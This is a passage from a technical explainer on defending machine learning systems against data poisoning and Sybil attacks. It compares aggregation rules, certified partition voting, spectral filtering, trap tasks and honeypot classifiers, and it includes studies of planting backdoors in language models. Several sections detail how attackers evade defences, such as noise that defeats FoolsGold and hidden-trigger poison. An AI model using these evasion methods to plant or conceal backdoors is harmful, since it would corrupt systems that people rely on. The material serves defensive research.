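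On handwritten digits, the model's error rate was 21% when it learned only from the reference sample and 5% with FLTrust, so the clients' data were still useful. The error rate rose to 94% under an adaptive attack when the server also averaged in its own update with full trust. It also rose to 94% when the rescaling step was removed and attackers magnified their updates.

In a test on digits spread evenly among the clients, FLTrust kept the error at 4% even with 60% of the clients malicious, so a majority of Sybils does not always defeat it. But the method depends on the reference sample. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the clients' data and the reference sample come from the same distribution, and that the loss function is simpler than a neural network's. The guaranteed error also grows with √(d/s), where d is the number of model parameters and s is the sample size, so 100 examples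 give a weak guarantee for a model with millions of parameters. If the sample leaves out a group of users, honest clients from that group may get low trust scores.

### Partition the data and take a vote

Robust aggregation of updates limits the average damage but does not guarantee any particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that does. The developer assigns each training item to a partition based on the item's hash and trains a separate submodel on each partition. The submodels then vote on every question.

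A planted item enters only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 submodels vote 160 to 90 for "harmless" over "spam". Each vote that switches to "spam" narrows the gap of 70 by two, so 35 switches would tie the vote at 125 each. The certificate is the number of planted items guaranteed not to change the answer. If a tie goes to "harmless", it is half the gap, rounded down, which is 35 here. If a tie goes to "spam", it is 34.

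Deleting an item also counts as one change, but altering an item counts as two, because the altered version may move to a different partition. The certificate holds whatever the planted items contain. It also covers backdoors that an attacker plants through training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out.

Using more submodels allows a larger certificate, up to half the number of submodels, but leaves each submodel with less training data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits and 50,000 small colour photographs.

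| Data | Submodels | Accuracy without poisoning | Planted or deleted items that at least half the test answers withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

The last column includes only answers that are both correct and certified. With 250 submodels, each was trained on about 200 photographs and was right only 35% of the time, so a 160–90 vote would be unusually decisive for that kind of data. Newer learning methods would probably be more accurate, but splitting the data would still make each submodel worse.

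The results were much better when the attacker could change only labels. Each submodel could then learn from all the pictures without their labels and use only its own share of the labels. With 250 submodels, accuracy on the photographs was 90.3%, and at least half the test answers were correct and would stay correct despite up to 124 false labels. This version suits a company that owns its pictures but pays outsiders to label them.

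*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by splitting the data more finely and using each piece in several submodels in a fixed pattern. There may not be room for very large improvements. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition-and-vote methods are within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when their submodels use the most data-efficient learning method.

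Large language models are harder to protect this way. In the experiments described earlier, 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. To certify any answer against that many, a developer would need at least 500 submodels that all agreed. Fine-tuning 500 copies of one pretrained model would take less computation, but any poison in the pretraining data would then reach every copy, and the certificate would not cover that poison.

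### Assign whole sources to partitions

A certificate that covers 35 items offers little protection against someone who can post 100,000 pages. In the invented crawl from the previous section, the hostile site's pages would spread over all 250 partitions and make up about 9% of each.

If the developer hashes the site's name instead of the page, all 100,000 hostile pages go into one partition. They make up about 96% of it and probably ruin that submodel, but they change at most one vote. A certificate of 35 now covers changes to 35 whole sites, however many pages each one has. Altering a site's pages counts as only one change, because the site's name stays the same and so does its partition.

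The certificate then depends on counting sources correctly. At the invented price of $10 per domain, an attacker could buy 36 sites for $360. The Pravda network's 150 or so sites could reach more than 35 partitions unless the developer recognised them as one source. If honest sites copy a planted article, each copy can also affect another partition, so the developer should remove near-duplicates across sites. This must happen before the data is partitioned, using a rule that an attacker cannot exploit to delete honest pages, because deletions also count towards the certificate's limit.

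A large honest source, such as a medical encyclopedia, would also go into a single partition, so the other 249 submodels would not train on it. The developer could verify the encyclopedia and then divide it among all the partitions, but the certificate would no longer apply if an attacker took over the encyclopedia.

### Small shifts within honest variation

An attacker who knows the rule doesn't need to send extreme values. If the three Sybils in the first example report 1.3, the highest honest value, no single value looks suspicious. The table compares the rules when the defender allows for three dishonest sources out of ten, or seven out of fifteen, the most that these versions of the rules permit. The correct answer is always 1.0, and the filter stops when the variance falls below 0.05.

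| Rule | Three Sybils report 3.0 | Three Sybils report 1.3 | Eight Sybils report 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.09 | 2.07 |
| Median | 1.15 | 1.15 | 3.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.15 | 1.15 | 3.00 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.00 | 1.21 | 3.00 |
| Filter | 1.00 | 1.09 | 3.00 |

Krum and Multi-Krum do worst in the middle column because they favour values that are close to others, and the distance between identical Sybil values is zero. The mean does better than most of the robust rules because it gives full weight to the low honest values.

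One reply is that such an attack can do only limited harm. Jain and Orlitsky found that dishonest batches did little damage when they were very close to the honest ones and were easy to detect when they were far away. Attacks at distances in between did the most damage, and Jain and Orlitsky reported results for the worst distance they found. A rating site that calculates one average may be able to accept the remaining error.

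The reply is weaker for a model that trains over thousands of rounds, because Sybils can push in the same direction every time. If honest updates to a parameter average zero, even a small, constant push will eventually move it a long way. A backdoor may also need only a small change to the model. The server can limit such attacks by making honest updates vary less, for example by asking clients to use more data per round or to send running averages of their recent updates. But these measures reduce only random variation, so updates from clients with different data will still differ.

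### Honest sources that really differ

Suppose seven of ten sources report 0 and three report 1. If the three reporting 1 are Sybils, the correct answer is 0. But if the Sybils are three of the sources reporting 0, then four honest sources report 0 and three report 1, with a mean of 0.43, and the 1s might come from a region where conditions are different. The data are identical in both cases, so a rule that returns 0 to protect the system in the first case also ignores the honest minority in the second.

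This example reaches a limit that applies to every robust rule. Bareilles and colleagues give it as

κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f)

With n = 10 and f = 3, κ* is at least 0.75, so no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.87 standard deviations of the honest values. This limit grows in absolute terms as the honest sources differ more.

In the FLTrust experiments, the attack designed for the median gave the trained model a 13% error rate when all clients had similar handwritten digits, and 43% when they had different mixtures of digits. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey of more than 200 papers by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, also concludes that differences between clients' data weaken robust aggregation and help attackers disguise their updates.

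The server can make updates more alike before applying a robust rule. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proposes replacing each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours. Another method, bucketing, averages small random groups of updates. This can spread the contamination, since one Sybil affects its whole group. If 20% of clients are Sybils and the groups are pairs, up to 40% of the pairs can contain one. Neither method shows which minority is honest. To determine that, the defender needs outside evidence, such as a reference sample that includes the minority.

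### When a weighted mean does better

Averaging can be a better choice than robust rules when attackers cannot send whatever they like. In label poisoning, attackers follow the training procedure but use false labels, which often limits how far their updates can differ from honest ones. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a weighted mean with five robust rules under this kind of attack in decentralised learning, where devices exchange models with their neighbours without a central server to combine them.

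In one experiment, each of ten devices had pictures of only one digit, and one device had reversed its labels, so that a 2 became a 7, for example. The weighted mean remained accurate in both of the networks tested, which connected the devices differently. In one network, the robust rules became much less accurate and did worse than the weighted mean. This was probably because each honest device had data no other device had, so a rule that discarded an unusual model could discard everything the network had learned about one digit, which did more harm than the false labels.

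The theory identifies three situations in which the weighted mean can win if honest data differ enough:

- Some honest devices have a larger share of poisoned neighbours than the network as a whole.
- The honest devices form separate groups that can communicate only through poisoned ones.
- The honest devices have few links with one another and many poisoned neighbours.

For example, if one device in ten is poisoned, a device that combines its own model with those of two neighbours may have one poisoned model among the three. A robust rule there has to cope with a poisoned share of one third, while the weighted mean spreads the poison across the whole network, where its share is only one tenth. Peng and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a similar advantage for the mean in federated learning with a central server.

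Averaging is still unsafe against Sybils that can send arbitrary updates. The proof assumes a limit on how far poisoned updates can be from the honest average, and model poisoning removes that limit. Even with label poisoning, an attacker can increase the damage by adding more Sybils. The result is most useful to a developer who collects labels from outsiders but runs the training itself, because the contributors then cannot send false updates.

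### Choosing a rule

Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 do not recommend one rule for every system. Bareilles and colleagues propose comparing rules by κ*. Their analysis favours the version of Multi-Krum that averages n − f updates, because it has the lowest proven upper limit of any Multi-Krum setting. They also list first steps such as mixing and bucketing as ways to improve a rule. Peng and colleagues advise choosing a rule according to the attack and the network. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues call for defences that adapt to changing conditions and large differences between clients.

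A defender can start with what contributors can send. If they supply only labels and honest sources differ widely, a mean with a limit on each source's weight is a reasonable baseline. A site with many ratings per user can filter whole batches, and one with a single rating per user can use the median or a trimmed mean. If clients send complete updates and most are probably honest, Multi-Krum is a reasonable start. If Sybils could become the majority, the defender needs a reference sample. Partition-and-vote is worth its drawbacks when the defender must prevent a few planted sources from changing any individual decision.

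Before deploying a rule, the defender should test it on honest data alone and measure the results separately for each region, language or other group. A rule that ignores a minority without an attack will probably treat that minority no better during one. The defender should then repeat the test with Sybils that know the rule, including some that submit identical contributions at the edge of the honest range. The next section gives the results of Fung and colleagues, who compared several of these rules under Sybil attacks.

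## Detect coordinated and planted data

Robust rules limit the influence of contributions that are far from the others. But a defender can often detect Sybils run by one party because their contributions are too similar to one another.

### Ten honest clients and up to nine Sybils

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, used federated learning to train a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held all the examples of one digit. The Sybils held pictures of 1s labelled as 7s.

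| Sybils | 1s classified correctly | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The two Sybils were only 17% of the twelve clients, but only one honest client had examples of the digit 1, so the Sybils outnumbered it two to one on that digit. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed, so a defender needs to measure it for each class separately.

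In their 2020 study, Fung and colleagues used up to nine Sybils and compared several ways of combining the updates. Averaging failed as soon as the Sybils outnumbered the one client with genuine 1s. Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to others, did especially badly, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of Sybils. Because each client had a different digit, the honest updates differed widely, while the Sybils' updates were close together, so Multi-Krum discarded honest updates and kept false ones. The median and the trimmed mean, which limit the effect of extreme values, also failed as the number of Sybils grew. These methods were similarly weak against a backdoor triggered by a small mark in the corner of a picture.

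The experiment is a hard test for any defence, because a real service usually has more than one honest client for each kind of data. But it resembles an attack on a rare subject or a small language, where there may be very few honest sources.

### How FoolsGold works

FoolsGold, the researchers' own defence, does not need an estimate of the number of Sybils. In each round:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. A single update depends partly on which examples the client happened to train on, and adding up many of them reduces this random variation.
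2. For every pair of clients, it calculates the cosine of the angle between their sums. It can give more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's answers.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, v. If client j has a higher v than client i, the server multiplies i's similarity to j by vᵢ/vⱼ. This "pardoning" step protects honest clients that resemble a Sybil by chance, since Sybils usually resemble one another even more.
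4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then divides all the results by the largest, so that at least one client keeps full weight.
5. It replaces each result a with ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5, then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. This moves most weights to one extreme or the other.
6. It multiplies each client's current update by the client's weight and adds the products to the model.

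In an invented example, two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. Honest client A has a similarity of 0.70 to one of them, and honest client B has a similarity of 0.10 to every other client.

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Weight after step 4 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Sybil | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Honest A | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Honest B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

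Without pardoning, A's final weight would be zero. Even with it, A loses more than half its influence.

### What FoolsGold catches and misses

FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils on 10 honest clients and kept the model's accuracy high. When Fung and colleagues removed step 5, the attack succeeded. If each Sybil had kept a weight of only 0.05, the 990 together would still have outweighed the honest clients by about five to one.

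A single attacker is harder for FoolsGold to detect because no other attacker resembles it. The researchers therefore added Multi-Krum, configured for one dishonest client. Together, the two defences stopped a simultaneous attack by five Sybils and a lone attacker, which neither could stop alone.

FoolsGold also produced a false positive in a test on network intrusion records with one attacker, where it penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. In tests on images of digits and faces, however, five Sybils never succeeded on more than 1% of the targeted images, even when all the honest clients had the same mixture of data. These tests had only ten honest clients. A service with 10,000 clients has about 50 million pairs to compare, so a chance resemblance that occurs in one pair in a million would affect about 50 pairs.

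Sybils that know the method can add noise that makes their updates look different but cancels out in the total. For example, two Sybils that would both send (1, 0) can send (1, 2) and (1, −2) instead. The sum is still (2, 0), but the cosine between the updates falls from 1 to −0.6. On the digits, this attack defeated FoolsGold when the server compared all the model's parameters. It failed when the server compared only the most important tenth, because the noise was mostly in parameters that hardly affected the answers. When the server compared only the top 1%, honest clients began to look alike and accuracy fell.

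Sybils can also compare their updates with each other and send poison only when the similarity is low. In a test with two Sybils, FoolsGold caught them if they sent poison at similarities above 0.27. Sending it only at lower similarities let them avoid detection but meant they could attack less often. An attacker who poisons only a quarter of the rounds needs four times as many Sybils for the same influence. An attacker with enough Sybils can still succeed, so FoolsGold works best when new identities are hard to create.

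The server also has to see each client's update, which some privacy measures prevent. Other measures add random noise to the updates. Jiang, Li and colleagues showed in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) that Sybils can hide behind this noise by adding more of their own. These attacks slowed training even when the server used Krum or the trimmed mean. The Sybils got past Krum by all sending the same noisy update, which a check for identical updates should catch. The researchers proposed excluding clients that report unusually large prediction errors, but a Sybil could presumably report a false figure.

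### Clusters, bursts and shared owners

Shared text is one sign that several websites have the same operator, and a developer can look for it even without model updates to compare. During the near-duplicate search described earlier, the developer can record which sites carry the same documents before removing the copies. A few matches are weak evidence, because honest newspapers also share text when they print the same agency reports. A group of sites is more suspicious if nearly everything on them matches, as it probably would for many of the Pravda network's sites. An attacker can avoid matches by generating new text for every page, as Poison Fountain does.

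Another sign is a burst of activity. The fake American think tank described earlier published 73 reports in two days. To judge whether a burst is unusual, a defender needs to know the normal rate. Suppose honest ratings of a kettle arrive independently at an average of four a day. Then 12 or more would arrive on about one day in 1,100, according to the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such events. A site with 10,000 such products would therefore see about nine honest bursts every day, and a sale or a television programme would cause more. An attacker can also avoid bursts by posting slowly, though this delays the attack.

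Registration and hosting records can link sites whose text and timing look unrelated. Domains registered in one batch or hosted on the same small private server may well have one owner. Sharing a large hosting company is not evidence of common ownership. If one company hosts a tenth of the 50,000 honest sites in the invented crawl, about 12.5 million pairs of honest sites share it.

When two different kinds of evidence suggest that sites have the same owner, a developer can reasonably group them, then apply one cap to the whole group or put it in one partition. If the evidence is wrong, grouping is safer than deletion because honest sites lose some weight but stay in the data.

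### Unusual internal representations

A backdoor can leave traces inside a model that are invisible in the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a search for these traces that resembles the variance filter in the previous section:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, record how the model represents every example, as a list of numbers taken from one of its later layers.
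3. Subtract the average for that label and find the direction v in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each example by ((representation − average) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

The method works because a model that has learned a backdoor treats the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label. The poisoned examples therefore cluster in the model's internal representations, far from the honest ones, even if the raw images show no such pattern.

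Tran and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 small photographs for each of ten labels. Adding 250 poisoned pictures made a model misclassify more than 90% of the test pictures that contained the trigger. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, its error rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

The defender has to guess how many poisoned examples there are, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every label. If the defender correctly guesses 250, it removes 375 examples from each of the ten labels. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed examples are clean. *SCRUB-FL*, a 2026 paper on federated learning, describes a variant that avoids the guess by flagging examples with scores well above the average, although the defender still has to choose the threshold.

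The theoretical guarantee is also weakest when there is little poison. It requires the average poisoned representation to be at least √(6/ε) standard deviations from the average honest one, where ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label. This is about 11 standard deviations when ε is 5%, but 77 when it is 0.1%. Detection can succeed at shorter distances, but it isn't guaranteed.

An attacker can make the distance between poisoned and clean data smaller. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The method flagged 135 pictures per set, but in most sets none of these were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which category to search. The model represented the poisoned pictures much like clean ones. Better detection would also be useful for code models, since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor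 Detection* (2025) reports that backdoors in them can work every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Tracing a suspect answer to its training data

Once someone notices a suspicious answer from a model, the defender can use training-data attribution to rank the training examples by how much they contributed to it. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, but this takes far too much computation for a language model. Most practical methods instead estimate how each example changed the model's parameters, but that effect is spread over billions of parameters and is hard to separate from noise.

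In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a model's internal representations to look for the training examples most similar to a suspicious answer. For each training example, they record how the model represents the prompt just before it answers and how that representation would have to change to produce the first word of the answer. They do the same for the suspicious answer and rank the training examples by cosine similarity to it. They can then find which words in a high-ranking example mattered most.

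Researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data in which 5% of the examples planted a backdoor. When they gave their method a backdoored answer, at least 99.9% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were poisoned. For the six older methods they tested, the figure was between 2.5% and 9.8%, so most did about as well as choosing at random.

The result is impressive, but the researchers had poisoned the fine-tuning data themselves. Applying the method to pretraining would mean storing representations for billions of documents. The defender also needs a bad answer to start from, so the method can't trace a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. It is most useful in an investigation, where a few documents confirmed as poisoned can lead investigators to their source, and then to everything else that source supplied.

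Inspecting training examples one at a time can miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* describes poisoned examples that sometimes failed to teach a backdoor by themselves but taught it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples showed the model what to do without the trigger, so it could learn that the trigger made the difference. After removing suspicious examples, the developer still has to test a model trained on the rest.

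### Trap tasks

When people label data, a defender can plant trap tasks whose answers the defender already knows. A labeller who flips a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes/no traps all right. But an honest labeller who is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Allowing one mistake raises the honest labeller's chance of passing to 91% and the coin-flipper's to about 1%.

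*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of traps should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who provides 100 labels would see 10 traps, and one who provides 10,000 would see 100. The rule comes from work on estimation tasks, such as guessing the price of a product, so other kinds of tasks may need a different number.

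Sybils that share answers can learn to recognise the traps. Suppose a company sends each ordinary picture to three labellers but draws all its traps from a pool of 50. If an attacker's 250 accounts each see ten traps, each trap appears an average of 50 times across those accounts, while no ordinary picture appears more than three times. The attacker can then label the pictures that appear often correctly and mislabel the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which deals with people who label data for language models, also notes that collusion can defeat traps.

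A defender can make traps harder to recognise by showing each one no more often than an ordinary task and then retiring it. This uses up traps quickly, so some companies may need software that creates new ones from labelled examples. Traps do little against a labeller who is honest on every subject except the one under attack, so the defender needs traps on that subject too.

Alternatively, the defender can choose which items to check after all the ratings are in, so the Sybils cannot recognise them in advance. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) describes a method of this kind for finding the best items in a collection. Each person rates a limited number of randomly assigned items, and the defender then judges a few items personally. The method does not assume an honest majority, and it allows for dishonest raters who collude and know how the honest ones behave. It also suits work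 with no single correct answer, such as translation, where a trap would be hard to design.

### A honeypot inside the model

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, use "honeypot" in another sense, for a small extra classifier that learns the backdoor so that the main model doesn't. They noticed that the early layers of a language model contain enough information to recognise typical triggers, such as an odd word or unusual sentence structure, but not enough to understand what a text means. A classifier attached to the first layer therefore learns the trigger quickly and the real task poorly.

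During fine-tuning, the honeypot gets a head start and uses a penalty that favours examples it already finds easy. The main model then learns from each example only if

honeypot's loss on the example / main model's recent average loss

is above a threshold, set at 0.1. If the honeypot's loss is 0.02 and the main model's average is 0.7, the ratio is about 0.03, so the main model ignores the example. An honest example with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.86 and counts in full. After training, the developer removes the honeypot.

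Tang and colleagues tested the method on a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, using four kinds of trigger. Without the defence, every backdoor worked 100% of the time. With it, the backdoors worked about 7% of the time for an inserted word, 8% for an inserted sentence, 21% for a change of style and 23% for a change of sentence structure. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most two percentage points. They also tested attackers who tried to make the poison harder for the honeypot to learn, and the backdoor worked less than 25% of the time.

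The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because at 0.05 the inserted word triggered the backdoor 35% of the time, and at 0.8 accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 67%. The models were small text classifiers, not chatbots. The method depends on the backdoor being easier to learn than the real task, and newer attacks use poison with no obvious trigger.

*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) can be mistaken for a defense of training data because of its name, but it detects attacks on a model in use. It builds a hidden mark into the model during training by adding the mark to some examples and changing their labels. People who later craft inputs to fool the model tend to reproduce the mark without knowing it. On handwritten digits, the method caught 54.0% of the crafted inputs and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the ordinary ones. The paper gives its detection rate as 69.5%, but its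 own results list that figure as overall accuracy.

### Recent tests on language-model data

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of these methods on language-model data in *Phantom Transfer*, which exam­ined 11 ways of cleaning a dataset. They first checked that the main filters worked on easier cases. Both a comparison of word frequencies and a language-model judge found every example that contained an odd trigger word.

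They then tried a subtler poison made of short, ordinary-looking answers that didn't mention a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, but made a model favour it. No filter in the main comparison removed more than 6% of these answers, even when the researchers told the judge the target and how the attack worked. The filters also flagged 3.6% to 7.8% of clean data, so they did little better than chance.

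The table shows how often one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, named the target when asked for its favourite thing of that kind. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
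| Clustering of representations | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

In this model, paraphrasing cut the rate by at least half for three of the four targets, though Draganov and colleagues describe its effect as marginal. Paraphrasing still left a strong preference, and the rate rose for the fourth target, the United Kingdom.

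The test is weaker evidence against spectral signatures and clustering than it appears. Both methods look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, but in the main experiments every training example was poisoned, so there was no clean majority. The attack's effect also depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A few hundred poisoned examples would therefore probably have little effect in a large mixed dataset. The greater danger is a fine-tuning dataset that comes entirely from one untrustworthy supplier, and in that case the supplier's identity may be better evidence of poisoning than anything in the text.

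### Why most alarms can be false

Even a filter that catches every planted document can be hard to use if planted documents are rare. If π is the planted share of the documents, t the share of planted documents that the filter flags and f the share of honest ones it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged documents that are really planted is

π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose a crawl of 1,000,000 documents contains 250 that plant a simple backdoor with an odd trigger word. In a test by Draganov and colleagues, a language-model judge caught all examples of this kind but also flagged 7.8% of clean data. At those rates, it would flag all 250 planted documents and about 78,000 clean ones, so only one flagged document in 313 would be planted. Checking them by hand at one minute each would take about 1,300 hours. Deleting them all without review would remove the poison but also nearly 8% of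 the clean data, and if the deleted pages were mostly about certain subjects, the remaining data would under-represent them.

Adding up the flags for each source makes planted documents much easier to find. If they come from five sites with 50 pages each, every page on those sites would be flagged. An honest site with 20 pages would have one or two flagged on average, and if the false flags were random, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a million. The reviewer could then start with five sites instead of 78,000 documents.

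In practice, however, the judge's mistakes are not random. When it wasn't told what to look for, it tended to flag text that suggested an AI system was misbehaving. An honest site about AI safety could therefore have most of its pages flagged, so someone should read a sample of them before excluding the site.

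## Test the defences together and repair a poisoned system

A developer who has installed identity checks, source caps, a robust rule and a filter still doesn't know how well they will work together against an attacker who has studied them. Published evaluations are a limited guide. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that many used easy tests. About 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. About 30% tested only on handwritten digits, which are so easy to learn that a model may withstand poison without any defence. Around half gave every client the same mixture of data, and only 4% measured results for individual clients.

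### A test plan

1. Set the attacker's budget in money and work out how many identities of each kind it buys.
2. Write down what the attacker knows. Assume at least that the attacker knows which defence is in use.
3. Raise the Sybil share in steps from a few per cent to more than half, and record where each defence fails.
4. Freeze the defence and let the attacker adapt to it. When an attack succeeds, freeze the attack, improve the defence and start again.
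5. Measure the harm to each class, region and group of honest sources as well as overall accuracy, and repeat the measurements with no attack.
6. Judge the model on a reference sample that no contributor supplied or could alter.
7. Repeat every test from several random starting points and report each result, not only the average.

The fourth step follows a proposal by Forethought, which also suggests strengthening the attacker in stages. The attacker is first allowed to insert more data at any point in training, then to make repeated attempts against the frozen defence, and finally to inspect the model partway through training. Forethought has not published results from such a test.

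An attacker's budget is more informative than the share of clients they control, because identities differ so much in price. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) trained an image classifier across 1,000 clients, using a server that took the median of their updates. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1, but that only one in 100 has the target app and its real data. The table shows the best accuracy the model reached when the attacker controlled 20% of the clients.

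| Attacker's clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 hijacked, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 hijacked, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 hijacked | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The attacker in the second row used one client's images to generate synthetic ones for the fake clients. This did almost as much damage as the attack in the last row, at an eightieth of the price. The prices are assumptions, and the attackers with real data also used a stronger attack than the one with only fake clients. But the synthetic-image attack by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, relies on the same combination, so a test plan should include it.

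### A test on hospital records

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) carried out much of this plan. They took the records of 546,028 adult admissions to one hospital system and divided them among ten simulated hospitals. In one division, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions each, with death rates from 0.11% to 10.5%. The hospitals jointly trained a small neural network to predict which patients died during their stay.

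Only 2.16% of the patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would be right almost 98% of the time. The researchers therefore measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for random guessing, and below 0.5 if the model tends to give survivors the higher risk scores.

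Between two and 15 Sybils joined the ten hospitals in round 10, making up 17% to 60% of the participants. The researchers measured the damage at round 50. In one attack, the Sybils all sent the same random update. In another, each added its own noise to that update to look different from the rest. In a third, each trained normally on 5,000 real records with the labels reversed. The researchers configured each robust rule with the actual number of Sybils, as far as its formula allowed.

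The table gives the AUC with ten Sybils, exactly half the participants. The gate in the last row is an identity check.

| Defence | Identical updates | Strong noise added | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | failed | 0.89 |
| Identity gate, then plain average | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

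When five Sybils made up a third of the participants, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all withstood the reversed labels, with AUCs of 0.88 or 0.89. Testing only at that share would have missed their collapse when Sybils made up half of the participants.

FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other, kept the AUC at 0.888 against identical Sybils even when they made up 60% of the participants. But five noisy Sybils reduced the AUC to 0.464. The noise made their updates less alike than those of the honest hospitals, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. The Sybils held about a third of the total weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26.

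Krum, which favours updates close to one another, had the opposite weakness. Ten identical Sybils defeated it, but ten noisy ones did not.

The amount of noise also mattered. If each Sybil adds noise σ times as large as the shared update, the expected cosine similarity between two Sybils is

1 / (1 + σ²)

This is 0.99 for σ = 0.1, 0.92 for σ = 0.3 and 0.5 for σ = 1, the level in the table. With ten Sybils at the two lower levels, Krum and FoolsGold resisted the attack, but the median produced a useless model with an AUC of 0.5. No single noise level defeated all three rules, but an attacker who knows which rule the server uses needs to defeat only that one, so a test should try a range of noise levels.

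### The identity gate and the insider it admits

The gate accepts updates only from hospitals with a credential. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, checks each hospital and signs its credential. The credential expires, and the issuer can revoke it. In every round, each hospital records a hash of its update in a shared ledger, and the server uses only updates that match an accepted record.

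During training, the gate rejected all 15,785 Sybil submissions, and the AUC stayed at its attack-free level for every Sybil share and strategy. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software enforces the rule. As with personhood credentials, the protection depends on an honest issuer. Ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils just as well if the hospitals trusted one operator to check them. The ledger instead lets every member check who was admitted.

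A real hospital that reverses its own labels passes the gate. When the largest hospital did so, the gate with a plain average gave AUCs of 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480 in three runs, none of them close to the mean of 0.746. When the two largest did, the AUCs were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. With the median in place of the average, the AUC stayed at about 0.89 in both cases, because one or two insiders were a small minority of the ten hospitals. The gate with the median also held against every number of identical Sybils tested, up to 15. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend combining the gate and the median.

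The evidence for that combination is promising but narrow. The hospitals were simulated from one system's records, and nobody tested a backdoor, colluding insiders or an insider that exaggerated how much data it held. That exaggeration would not help an attacker against the median, which counts every hospital once.

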